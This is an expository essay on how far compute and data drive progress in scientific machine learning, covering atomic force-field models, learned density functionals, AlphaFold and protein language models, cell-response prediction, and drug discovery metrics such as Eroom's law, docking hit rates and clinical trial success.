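| Test | Small model (1.2) | Medium model (1.1) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New materials, per atom | 17 | 18 | 10–20 |
| Molecules on unfamiliar catalysts | 65 | 46 | 100 |
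| Molecules with unfamiliar compositions | 44 | 60 | 43 |
| Gases in unfamiliar porous frameworks | 303 | 294 | 100 |

The models meet the targets for materials and catalysts, come close for molecules, and miss badly for the porous frameworks, which matter for capturing carbon dioxide from air. Model size makes little difference. On the molecule test, the newer small model beats one with eight times as many active parameters.

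Because of the 6-ångström limit, UMA calculates no force between a surface and a molecule that starts 7 ångströms away. On a test of widely separated molecules, the small model's error fell from 195 to 32 meV between versions 1.1 and 1.2, again without more active parameters.

An atomic model with low average error can still produce simulations that fail before they finish. *UniFFBench* (2025) evaluates general atomic models against laboratory measurements. The models' speeds per step differed by a factor of 4, but their practical efficiency, which accounts for failed simulations, differed by a factor of more than 53.

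### Learned density functionals

UMA's error figures are also limited because they measure the difference from DFT, not from nature. DFT would be exact if chemists knew the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler interactions between electrons. They have proposed hundreds of approximations to it. To predict reactions reliably, they want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (43 meV), because at room temperature an error that size in an energy barrier changes the predicted reaction rate about fivefold.

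Luise and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network, Skala, to serve as the exchange-correlation functional, the term that density functional theory has to approximate. Their training set contains about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from coupled-cluster and similarly accurate calculations on small molecules. Skala's weighted average error on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The best conventional functional in their main comparison has an error of 3.2 and belongs to a class that takes 3 to 6 times as long to evaluate. Skala's average error for the energy needed to break molecules into atoms was 0.92 kilocalories per mole on a set of 183 simple molecules, which meets chemists' goal of 1 kilocalorie per mole.

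Skala's accuracy improved as Luise and colleagues added more kinds of data. Early versions predicted the shapes of molecules no better than much simpler functionals. After the researchers added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, Skala matched or beat the best conventional functionals. They did not publish a curve of error against training compute, and Skala has only 385,000 parameters, so the evidence suggests that the gains came from better data.

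Skala was trained on very little data about transition metals, which are important in catalysts, and performs about as well on them as established functionals. Molecules with strongly interacting electrons are a bigger obstacle because the reference calculations become unreliable or require too much computation. More training compute won't fix that until someone finds a practical way to produce correct reference values.

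### When a substitute inherits errors

With UMA, ten times the compute can handle ten times as many atoms, compared with only 2.15 times as many for simpler DFT. This works because most of the forces on an atom come from its neighbours, so small structures contain much of the information the model needs for large ones. Skala's compute still grows with the cube of the number of atoms, as in simpler DFT, but its results are more accurate because it was trained on data from a better method than DFT.

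A model trained only on DFT has no such source of correction. OMat24 and OMol25 use different functionals, and UMA takes an input that specifies which functional to match. Even a perfectly trained model would reproduce that functional's errors.

Learned models can occasionally be more accurate than the solver that produced their training data. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) used a coarse solver that wrongly weakens waves as they travel, especially short ones. They fitted a very simple model to the solver's output at one wavelength, and it was more accurate than the solver at some shorter wavelengths because it was too simple to copy the full pattern of errors. Neural networks showed a similar advantage on two basic flow equations, though the advantage depended on the equation, the network and how far ahead the network predicted.

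The coarse solver used the right equation but solved it inaccurately. A wrong cloud formula or density functional is a different problem because it puts the same error throughout the training data, as if it were physics. Koehler and Thuerey's mechanism gives no reason to expect a network to correct that error.

To get around the problem in chemistry, Luise and colleagues propose using Skala to calculate larger molecules and then training fast atomic models on the results. If both steps preserve the accuracy, chemists could get close to coupled-cluster answers with computation that grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Climate modellers could try something similar by simulating small patches of cloud in fine detail, under both present and warmer conditions, and training a model on the results to replace the simplified formulas. They would still have to check that model against satellite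 records from a climate that has warmed much less than the one they want to predict.

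## Protein structure, protein function and cell behaviour

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists want to predict that shape from its amino acid sequence. They also want to predict how changing an amino acid affects what the protein does, and how a cell responds when a gene becomes more or less active. Machine learning models now predict most shapes well and the effects of mutations moderately well. In tests published in 2025, their predictions of how cells respond were often no better than those made with simple arithmetic.

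Compute explains little of this difference, since some of the best-known structure and function models used similar amounts. Data coverage, the extent to which the training data include the kinds of cases to be predicted, explains much more.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicted structures

Determining one protein structure by experiment can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Researchers have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since the 1970s, and journals have required this since the 1990s. The archive supplied roughly 130,000 unique protein structures, which would cost about $13 billion to replace at $100,000 each.

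Those structures cover less than 0.1% of known proteins, but biologists have the sequences of hundreds of millions more, because they can read a protein's sequence from DNA. Related sequences from different species contain clues about structure. Suppose two amino acids lie far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may keep working only if the other becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together over millions of years. A program can line up the related sequences, look for such pairs and infer which parts of the chain are probably in contact. Each contact rules out an enormous number of the about 10^47 shapes possible for a chain of 100 amino acids.

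The field also had a trustworthy test in the CASP contest, held every two years since 1994. CASP uses structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, so nobody can tune a method to the answers. Hill and Stein report that, up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. The organisers had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

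AlphaFold 2 keeps one table of the related sequences and another of the relationships between every two positions in the protein. Its network repeatedly updates each table using the other. This lets it enforce basic geometry: if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The network then places the atoms and feeds its answer back in to refine it. DeepMind trained the network on the archive and on the network's own most confident predictions for proteins without a known structure.

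AlphaFold's training run was small by the standards of language models. DeepMind used 128 TPUv3 cores, Google's AI processors, for about 11 days (Jumper and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). If the processors ran at 40% of their peak speed, the run used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-2's training run and several thousand times less than GPT-4's.

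More data can't explain most of the rise in score from 60 to 90 between 2018 and 2020, because the Protein Data Bank grows by about 10% a year and was only about a fifth larger. Scale probably contributed something, but at the slope in Thompson and colleagues' five-point fit, a 30-point gain would have needed about 30,000 times the compute. Most of the gain came from the new design, which could work only because the archive and the related sequences already existed. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how much ten times the compute would have improved the score with the design fixed.

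### Where structure prediction still fails

AlphaFold 2 needs enough related sequences to predict a protein's structure accurately. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially with fewer than about 30 sequences and improved only slightly beyond about 100. The model performs nearly as well when the archive contains no similar structure.

Some structure models, such as Meta's ESMFold, replace the lined-up sequences with a language model trained on millions of proteins, and they have a similar weakness. *One Protein Is All You Need* (2024) describes cases in which ESMFold failed because its language model predicted the protein's own sequence badly. Training the model a little more on that single sequence before predicting the structure raised ESMFold's average score on 18 difficult proteins from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Seven predictions improved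 significantly and two got moderately worse. The method also improved 19% of the structures in a large database of viral proteins.

Extra compute can help with poorly covered proteins if researchers use it on the right protein. But the average of 0.50 is still low, and further training on one sequence can't supply the missing related sequences.

Many proteins also change shape as they work, and a single predicted structure shows only one of those shapes. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) lists this movement, along with how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules, among the things AlphaFold 2 doesn't provide. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts proteins bound to other molecules. But some uses, including drug design, need almost exact atomic positions, and an average score near 90 doesn't guarantee that accuracy at the site where a drug binds.

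### What AlphaFold changed in the laboratory

Hill and Stein found no noticeable decline in the number of experimental structures that structural biologists deposited after DeepMind released its predictions in July 2021, which suggests that the predictions had not replaced experiments. Researchers used the predictions to help interpret their experiments. X-ray data, for instance, are easier to turn into a structure when there is a roughly correct model to start from. Hill and Stein caution that scientists may also prefer to continue the work they trained for, and that predictions could still replace experiments later.

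Hill and Stein then looked at research that uses structures. Before AlphaFold, only 8% of about 570,000 well-studied proteins had an experimental structure, so the release added much more new information about the other 92%. Basic research on those proteins rose by 15–40% relative to proteins that already had a structure. In one case, a predicted structure led biologists to suspect that a little-studied protein called Tmem81 helps sperm recognise egg cells, and experiments supported the idea. Hill and Stein saw no similar increase in early tests of potential drugs, although these results are noisy and companies don't publish much of their testing.

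A relative increase of 15–40% in one kind of research is valuable, but it is much smaller than the fall in the cost of a structure. A researcher who has a protein's structure still has to find out what the protein does.

Mohnen and Gans compared proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently with those it doesn't, before and after its release. For a protein fully covered by confident predictions, new experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. Structures of previously unsolved proteins didn't increase. Biologists deposited more structures showing proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, but fewer from new protein families or with new folds.

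The 41% doesn't necessarily contradict Hill and Stein's flat total. If laboratories moved effort from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, the gap between the two groups would widen even if the total stayed the same.

However, Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel structures, which were also more likely to differ from known ones. Comparing users with non-users is risky because the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, as Hill and Stein note. But they also cite work by Qian, who found that researchers moved away from well-predicted proteins, especially proteins with limited demand from other fields. Whether AlphaFold has broadened or narrowed the search for structures is still unsettled.

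The protein structures that researchers determine today will become training data for later models. More structures of proteins in motion would fill one of AlphaFold 2's gaps, but another would remain, however much compute later models used, if researchers determined fewer structures from unexplored families.

### Protein language models and ProteinGym

A protein language model learns from sequences alone. Its developers hide some of the amino acids in a natural protein and train the model to fill them in. To judge a mutation, the model compares the probability it gives to the new amino acid with the probability it gives to the original one:

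score = ln p(new) − ln p(original)

A score near zero means the mutation looks natural and is probably harmless. A very negative score means evolution seems to select against it. The model needs no laboratory measurements of mutations to make this prediction.

The standard test is *ProteinGym*, which Notin, Kollasch and colleagues assembled from experiments that each measure thousands of mutants of one protein. It covers 217 experiments on 187 proteins and about 2.5 million variants. For each experiment, the test compares the model's ranking of the variants with the measured ranking, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The overall score averages these correlations across five properties: activity, binding, expression, stability and the fitness of the organism (*recAMPLIFY*, 2026).

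Larger protein language models have not reliably scored higher. In his 2025 post *Have we hit the scaling wall for protein language models?*, Pascal Notin answered yes. According to arogozhnikov's summary in *protein lms* (2026), performance in several model families levels off above a billion parameters and declines above five billion. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* that Meta's ESM-2 did better with 650 million parameters than with 15 billion, xTrimoPGLM with 3 billion than with 100 billion, and ProGen3 with 1 or 3 billion than with 46 billion.

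The cleanest comparison by compute is in *HyPLM Technical Report* (Lin, Zhou and Zhou, 2026), which tested 29 models with the same code. One of them, HyPLM-Flash, was trained by Tencent's AI research agent. In the table, loss is the error in predicting hidden amino acids, so lower is better. The other models' ProteinGym scores are calculated from their reported differences from HyPLM-Flash.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on unseen proteins | ProteinGym score |
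|---|---|---|---|
| HyPLM-Flash | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.698 | 0.409 |
| ESM-2 650M | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.820 | 0.415 |
| E1-600M | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.811 | 0.420 |
| ESM C 600M | 2.1 × 10^22 | 1.720 | 0.406 |

None of the differences from HyPLM-Flash is statistically significant, nor are the differences from three larger models trained with 6 to 83 times as much compute. This slope has therefore been tested and is flat. The comparison is a little unfair to E1, which was designed to read related sequences alongside the target but had none here.

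AlphaFold 2's training run, at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, would be near the top of this table. Roughly the same amount of computation produced near-experimental accuracy in predicting structure, but a correlation of about 0.4 in predicting the effects of mutations. The two scores aren't in comparable units, but a correlation of 0.4 is not close to experimental accuracy.

Smaller training runs show a similar pattern. *No Generation without Representation* (2026) describes Proust, a model that comes within 0.01 of ESM-2 650M on ProteinGym with 62 times less training compute. Part of that reduction must come from a better design, so the comparison doesn't measure how much any one model improves with compute, but it does show how little ESM-2's extra compute added to its score.

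### Is the data running out?

An early study suggested that even the models' basic skill, predicting hidden amino acids, had stopped improving. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained models with 5 million to 650 million parameters and found that all levelled off at the same loss. A 35-million-parameter model, trained for one hour on one processor, reached a perplexity of 11.4, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 11 equally likely amino acids. The published perplexities for the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 and the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM were 11.0 and 10.8.

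Loss could probably fall below that plateau. Serrano and colleagues used at most 21 billion amino acids, while later models trained on hundreds of billions or more. In Lin and colleagues' tests, ESM-2's loss fell from 1.820 with 650 million parameters to 1.561 with 15 billion. Larger models predict sequences better, but it is unclear why this doesn't help them predict the effects of mutations.

Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested the effect of more data by comparing 14 models with the same design, each trained on the sequence database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. ProteinGym scores went up and down over the years, and fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models are not saturated, since performance still depends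 on which sequences the database contains. That conclusion is compatible with flat returns to adding sequences indiscriminately.

Differences in database coverage explain some of the pattern. Predictions for proteins with many known relatives tended to improve as the database grew, while predictions for those with few improved less or got worse. For beta-lactamase, a heavily studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6.

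Laboratory measurements helped much more. Without them, the best of the 14 models had an average correlation of 0.38. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the model's output using 10% of the measurements for each protein, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it rose to about 0.675. The last two figures are optimistic because mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and the test data. The overlap is even greater in their beta-lactamase test, where they trained on one experiment and predicted later ones that covered nearly the same mutations. Training on that single experiment gave a correlation of about 0.6 whichever model they used. Models without measurements did not match this until about 2020.

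Antibody models are also short of data. An antibody has two kinds of chain, and few data sets record which chains belong together. In *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models*, Ndung'u, Ward and Briney trained 15 models of different sizes on different amounts of paired data and concluded that data, not compute, was the main constraint. They estimate that a counterpart to ESM-2 650M would need about 5.5 million paired sequences.

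### Why better sequence prediction doesn't mean better function prediction

Hou and colleagues found that models predict the effects of mutations best when they are only moderately good at predicting the protein's sequence. Across 154 experiments, performance peaked when the model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 30%.

The scoring formula shows why. Suppose a model gives the original amino acid at some position a probability of 30%, a chemically similar one 20% and a very different one 0.5%. The similar mutation scores −0.4 and the different one −4.1, so the scores usefully separate the two. A larger model may have nearly memorised the protein and give the original amino acid 99.9% at nearly every position. Every mutation there then scores below −6.9, including the harmless ones, so the scores no longer show which positions matter. A very small model fails in the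 opposite way, because it gives all amino acids similar probabilities at every position and its scores are all close to zero.

The 8-million and 15-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2 both did poorly at predicting how mutations in PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer, affect cell growth. Their predictions had correlations below 0.3 with the measured effects, while the 150-million-parameter version reached 0.55.

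Most of the models' success comes from recognising sensitive positions. Protein engineers often want to know how the 19 possible replacements at a single position rank, but none of the models that Hou and colleagues examined averaged more than 0.3 on this task.

The probabilities also reflect which organisms biologists have sequenced. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life* reports that the species a protein comes from explains 26% to 69% of the variation in the likelihood that models assign it, after accounting for the type of protein. A mutation can get a low score just because it makes a protein less like those of well-studied species.

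A more basic problem is that evolution selects for survival, while a biologist may want something else. *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution* (2026) points out that one mutation can make an enzyme more stable but a worse catalyst, and a model can't learn from the sequences which property the user cares about. This fits Spinner and colleagues' results, in which improvement over the years was most consistent for experiments that measured the fitness of the whole organism, the property closest to what evolution selects for.

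The blogger Carlin makes the related complaint that ProteinGym combines very different experiments into one average, so a model could become much better at one kind of prediction while its average barely changed. The criticism is fair, but averaging can't explain why the largest ESM-2 model did so badly on PTEN.

### Models that got past the plateau

Some larger models do score higher. *Towards A Generative Protein Evolution Machine with DPLM-Evo* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model outperforms a 650-million-parameter one on ProteinGym. Its developers trained it to make substitutions instead of filling in hidden amino acids, which may avoid some of the overconfidence that Hou and colleagues describe. Two sizes are too few to show that performance will keep improving with size, and 3 billion parameters is below the size at which most other model families declined.

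In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that larger versions of ProGen3 gained more from training on laboratory measurements and could generate working proteins from a much wider range of families. The usual plateau therefore applies to predicting the effects of mutations without such measurements, and scale may help more with designing proteins or when good measurements are available.

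The largest recent gain on ProteinGym came from adding information at the time of prediction. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction*, started with existing models and left their parameters unchanged. For each protein, they looked up related sequences and counted how often each amino acid appears at each position. They then combined the two sources:

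combined score = (1 − α) × model score + α × score from relatives

The weight α is larger when the model's predictions for a protein seem uncertain or don't match the protein's relatives. Another step reduces the predicted effect of mutations on the protein's surface, where changes tend to do less harm, and of mutations in regions where the predicted structure is unreliable.

This improved all 71 combinations of model and scoring method that Tan and colleagues tested, by an average of 0.068 on ProteinGym. Their best system combines six versions of ProSST, a model that reads structure as well as sequence. It scores 0.556, compared with the previous record of 0.518 and about 0.41 for the models in the table above. According to arogozhnikov, ProSST performs best at only about 110 million parameters.

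Tan and colleagues' system uses structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. Better structure prediction has therefore improved function prediction indirectly, by supplying information that sequence models lacked. A score of 0.556 still leaves a lot unexplained, partly because of experimental noise, which no model could predict.

### Predicting how cells respond

Cell behaviour is harder to predict because the same change can have different effects in different cells. In a typical experiment, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of one gene, then measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell. A model that reliably predicted the results could make many of these experiments unnecessary. Developers have trained large models for this purpose on measurements from tens of millions of cells, hoping the models would learn general rules of how genes interact.

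Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five such models and two other deep learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. In one data set, researchers had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the remaining pairs.

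The main baseline adds together the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating gene A raises another gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and activating gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 3. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, which uses no data on pairs.

Adding two genes' separate effects works well because most pairs of genes don't interact strongly. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified about 5,000 clear departures from the sum, or 4%. Biologists would most want a model to find these departures, but none of the models found them better than a baseline that predicts no change from untreated cells. For single genes missing from the training data, no deep learning model consistently did better than a simple linear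 model or the average of the training results.

Critics object to how such tests measure success. Most genes hardly respond to a given change, and some respond similarly to almost any disturbance. A model that always predicts the average response can therefore have a low error even though its prediction is the same whichever gene is changed. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia and colleagues (2025) argue for giving more weight to the genes that do respond. Miller and colleagues (2025) report that deep learning models outperform uninformative baselines, such as the average, on measures calibrated in this way.

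This is a serious objection to using the average as a benchmark. It is weaker against the test on gene pairs, where the additive baseline makes a different prediction for each pair. It also doesn't show that the models are accurate enough to replace experiments, since a model can beat an uninformative guess and still be inaccurate.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025 to give the field a common blind test, much as CASP did for protein structure. Its scientists reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, one gene at a time, and measured about 300,000 cells. The organisers gave teams the data for 150 genes, used another 50 to rank them publicly during the contest, and used the last 100 for the final ranking.

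The challenge used three measures: whether a prediction identified the genes that changed significantly, whether it resembled the true result for the right gene more than the results for other genes, and how large its average error was. A prediction can do well on one measure and badly on another. If it gets the direction of every change right but makes each change ten times too large, it may still resemble the right gene's result most closely, but its average error will be very large. In protein structure, a single score captures most of what people want because there is usually one main shape to compare with.

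Even a perfect measure wouldn't solve the shortage of data. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 200 million possible pairs. The 124 pairs in the test above are fewer than one in a million of these, and they come from one type of cell under one set of conditions. Other cell types, drug doses and times after treatment multiply the possibilities.

Proteins have a huge number of possible sequences, but evolution has already tested many of them, and biologists can read the successful ones in living organisms. There is no comparable natural record of what happens to a cell when someone changes two of its genes. *AI for Biologists* (2026) argues more broadly that new kinds of data may help more than scale alone, because the vocabulary of biology isn't fixed and much of its data doesn't exist yet.

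Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' own results support this. Giving their linear model information about genes learned from large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than giving it random numbers. Information from experiments that altered the same genes in a different type of cell helped much more, and the resulting linear model outperformed the deep learning models.

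## Drug discovery and new materials

A drug has to work in a whole patient, which is harder to predict than a single cell's response to a change in one gene. Most drug candidates that reach human trials fail there, after the steps that computers speed up most.

### From target to approval

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, typically a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it so that it is potent, reaches the right tissue and isn't too toxic. If it does well in cells and animals, it moves on to human trials, which have three phases. The table gives estimates by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

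| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | several months | about 70% |
| II | up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| III | 300–3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the three shares gives a 6–7% chance of getting through all the trials. The data firm Citeline puts the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I at 6.7%, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a range from 19.1% for blood diseases to 4.5% for respiratory ones. Conter and Ion (2025) estimate a higher chance of approval, 8.3%, even though they start from the earlier preclinical stage.

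A drug takes about 14 years on average to go from first idea to launch, and eight to ten of those years fall between the first human dose and approval. The phases in the table add up to less than seven years, even at their longest. Gaps between trials add to the total, and they grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

Compute can shorten the search for a drug target and a molecule, and it can help researchers choose suitable patients and plan trials, but it can't speed up the treatment itself. In the Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine discovered with AI, patients take a daily pill for 52 weeks, according to CFi.CN's *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地* (2026).

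### Better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

The number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, falling about a hundredfold in total. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

Meanwhile, many of the tools improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. A chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s as at the start of the 1980s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Working out a protein structure with X-rays took less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years earlier, and testing a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper.

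Part of the explanation is that new drugs have to compete with old ones. Scannell, in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, points out that a good drug becomes cheap when its patent expires, so any new drug for the same disease has to be better to be worth its price. Generic drugs have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. Companies therefore move on to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory tests poorly predict what will help patients.

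The decline in productivity stopped around 2010. FDA approvals averaged 25 a year in 2000–2010, 34 in 2011–2017 and about 50 in 2018–2024, with 46 in 2025, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. Scannell calls the improvement in productivity modest compared with the earlier fall. The newer drugs also had fewer eligible patients each, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can build laboratory models that resemble the disease and find the patients who have it. Cheap sequencing helped here by improving the tests rather than by supplying more candidates to test.

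Success rates in clinical trials haven't improved in the same way. Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller found in *Trends in clinical success rates* that the chance of getting from Phase I to launch fell from 16.4% in 1996–1999 to 7.5% in 2008–2011, then rose to 11.6% in 2012–2014. Citeline's figures show that it has since fallen again, from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7%. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* attributes the decline to harder diseases and crowded fields, and describes Phase II as the hardest phase to pass.

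### Predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley built a simple mathematical model to explain how tools could improve so much while productivity fell. In the model, every drug candidate has a score Y on a laboratory test and a true merit R in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A value of 1 means the test ranks candidates exactly by their true merit, and 0 means the ranking is useless.

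A company takes a candidate forward if Y is above a threshold y, and the drug succeeds if R is above a threshold r. The share of chosen candidates that succeed is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Screening more candidates lets the company set y higher and still have something to take forward. Suppose that 1% of all candidates would succeed in patients. The formula then gives these success rates for the candidates that the company chooses:

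| Predictive validity | Taking the best 1 in 1,000 | Taking the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

With a validity of 0.4 and 1,000 candidates, the success rate is 14%. Screening ten times as many candidates raises it to 21%, while raising the validity to 0.5 without extra screening raises it to 23%. The difference is greater with a poor test. At a validity of 0.1, screening 100,000 candidates raises the success rate to only about 3%, whereas raising the validity to 0.2 and screening 1,000 raises it to 4.6%.

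Scannell and Bosley explain the paradox by suggesting that companies may have made huge gains in quantity while losing a little quality, and ended up worse off. Few people in drug discovery would notice a change of 0.1 in a correlation, while everybody would notice a tenfold increase in screening. In their model, scale still helps when the test is good. Tenfold more screening adds 12 percentage points at a validity of 0.5, but only 0.3 points at a validity of 0.1.

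Real projects use several tests in a row, but this doesn't make up for poor tests. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. If all the correlations are 0.9, four tests yield one good drug for every 22 candidates screened, and 91% of the drugs that pass are good. If the correlations are 0.3, they yield one for about every 739 candidates, and only 48% of the drugs that pass are good.

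The weak point of this account is that nobody has measured most of the correlations. A test's validity becomes known only after many of the compounds that passed it, and ideally some that failed, have gone through human trials. Scannell and Bosley present the historical decline in validity as a hypothesis. They suggest that good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs, as when animal models of bacterial infection led to drugs that worked so well that there was little reason to look for more.

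There is better evidence that some current tests are poor. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed up treatments that had worked in small rodents with acute injuries. Of 83 drug therapies, only three (3.6%) were later approved without major caveats as new treatments for the same injury. Under the loosest definition, which includes approval in a single region or for a different condition, the count was 41. A company screening compounds against these rodent models could use a lot of compute and still learn little about whether the compounds would work in patients.

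### Docking billions of molecules

More compute clearly helps with docking. A docking program takes the structure of a target protein, tries to fit each molecule from a virtual library into a pocket on its surface, and scores the fit. Chemists then make some of the best-scoring molecules and test whether they bind. Virtual libraries have recently grown 10,000-fold because suppliers now list billions of molecules that they haven't made but could make to order.

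Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, tested whether a larger library gives better results. Their target was AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. An earlier screen had docked 99 million molecules, and the new one docked 1.7 billion. The blog post *Virtual screening. Validated* gives the detailed results:

| | 99 million docked | 1.7 billion docked |
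|---|---|---|
| Molecules tested in the laboratory | 44 | 1,521 |
| Share that inhibited the enzyme | 11.4% | 22.4% |
| Share among the 44 top choices | 11.4% | 47.7% |

Docking 17 times as many molecules doubled the overall hit rate and quadrupled it among the top choices. But the smaller screen found only five inhibitors, so its true hit rate could plausibly be between 5% and 24%. Liu and colleagues found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred laboratory tests, many more than most docking projects run.

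The larger screen also yielded over fifty times as many inhibitors, mostly because the laboratory tested more molecules. The 22.4% hit rate is based on tests of 1,296 high-scoring molecules, 29 times as many as in the first screen. The doubling of the hit rate accounts for the remaining factor of two.

A third screen, of 13.2 billion molecules, extended the trend. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports hit rates of 2%, 25% and 37% for the three libraries, from smallest to largest. (The 2% is lower than the 11.4% above because it leaves out weak inhibitors.) Among the 187 best-scoring molecules from each of the two larger libraries, 27 from the 13.2 billion and 11 from the 1.7 billion were fairly strong inhibitors. The best docking scores improve log-linearly with library size, much like performance in chess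 or weather forecasting.

ChemSTEP, a program by Mailhot and colleagues, searched 13.2 billion molecules without docking them all. It docks a sample, picks a varied set of high scorers, docks molecules that resemble them, and repeats. It found 80% of the top-scoring molecules with about a five-hundredth of the docking, so the better algorithm had the same effect as several hundred times the compute.

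AmpC is a favourable case, because the group has studied it for years and it has a well-formed pocket. Mailhot and colleagues expect docking to struggle with the open surfaces where two proteins meet. The Medicine Maker also reports that false positives tend to get worse as libraries grow. Mailhot and colleagues find that molecules with high scores caused by flaws in the scoring method start to appear at cutoffs stricter than about the top one in a million. An imperfect checker causes the same problem in mathematics.

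Designing a molecule from scratch is an alternative to searching a library. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery used its Chai-2 model to design up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and half the targets had at least one design that bound. With earlier computational methods, laboratories had to screen thousands or millions of designs to get the same result.

However, binding is a proxy for clinical benefit. An antibody or small molecule that fits its target perfectly won't help patients if the target has little to do with their disease.

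### AI-discovered drugs in trials

If AI mainly improves molecules, AI-discovered drugs should do better than other drugs in Phase I, where many failures come from toxicity or from how the body handles the drug, but no better in Phase II, which tests whether acting on the target helps patients. The results so far fit this prediction. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group, found success rates of 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II, the latter close to the historical average.

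The samples are tiny. That analysis covered about two dozen molecules, according to ProMarket. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares the 40% with a current industry average of 29%, but notes that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials. Four successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

The most recent figures, from Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compare small companies' AI-enabled programs with similar programs that didn't use AI. The AI-enabled programs succeeded 75% of the time in Phase I, substantially more often than the others, and did about as well as the others in Phase II. Too few had completed Phase III to analyse. Roland cautions that the group is relatively small and that industry-wide success rates haven't changed.

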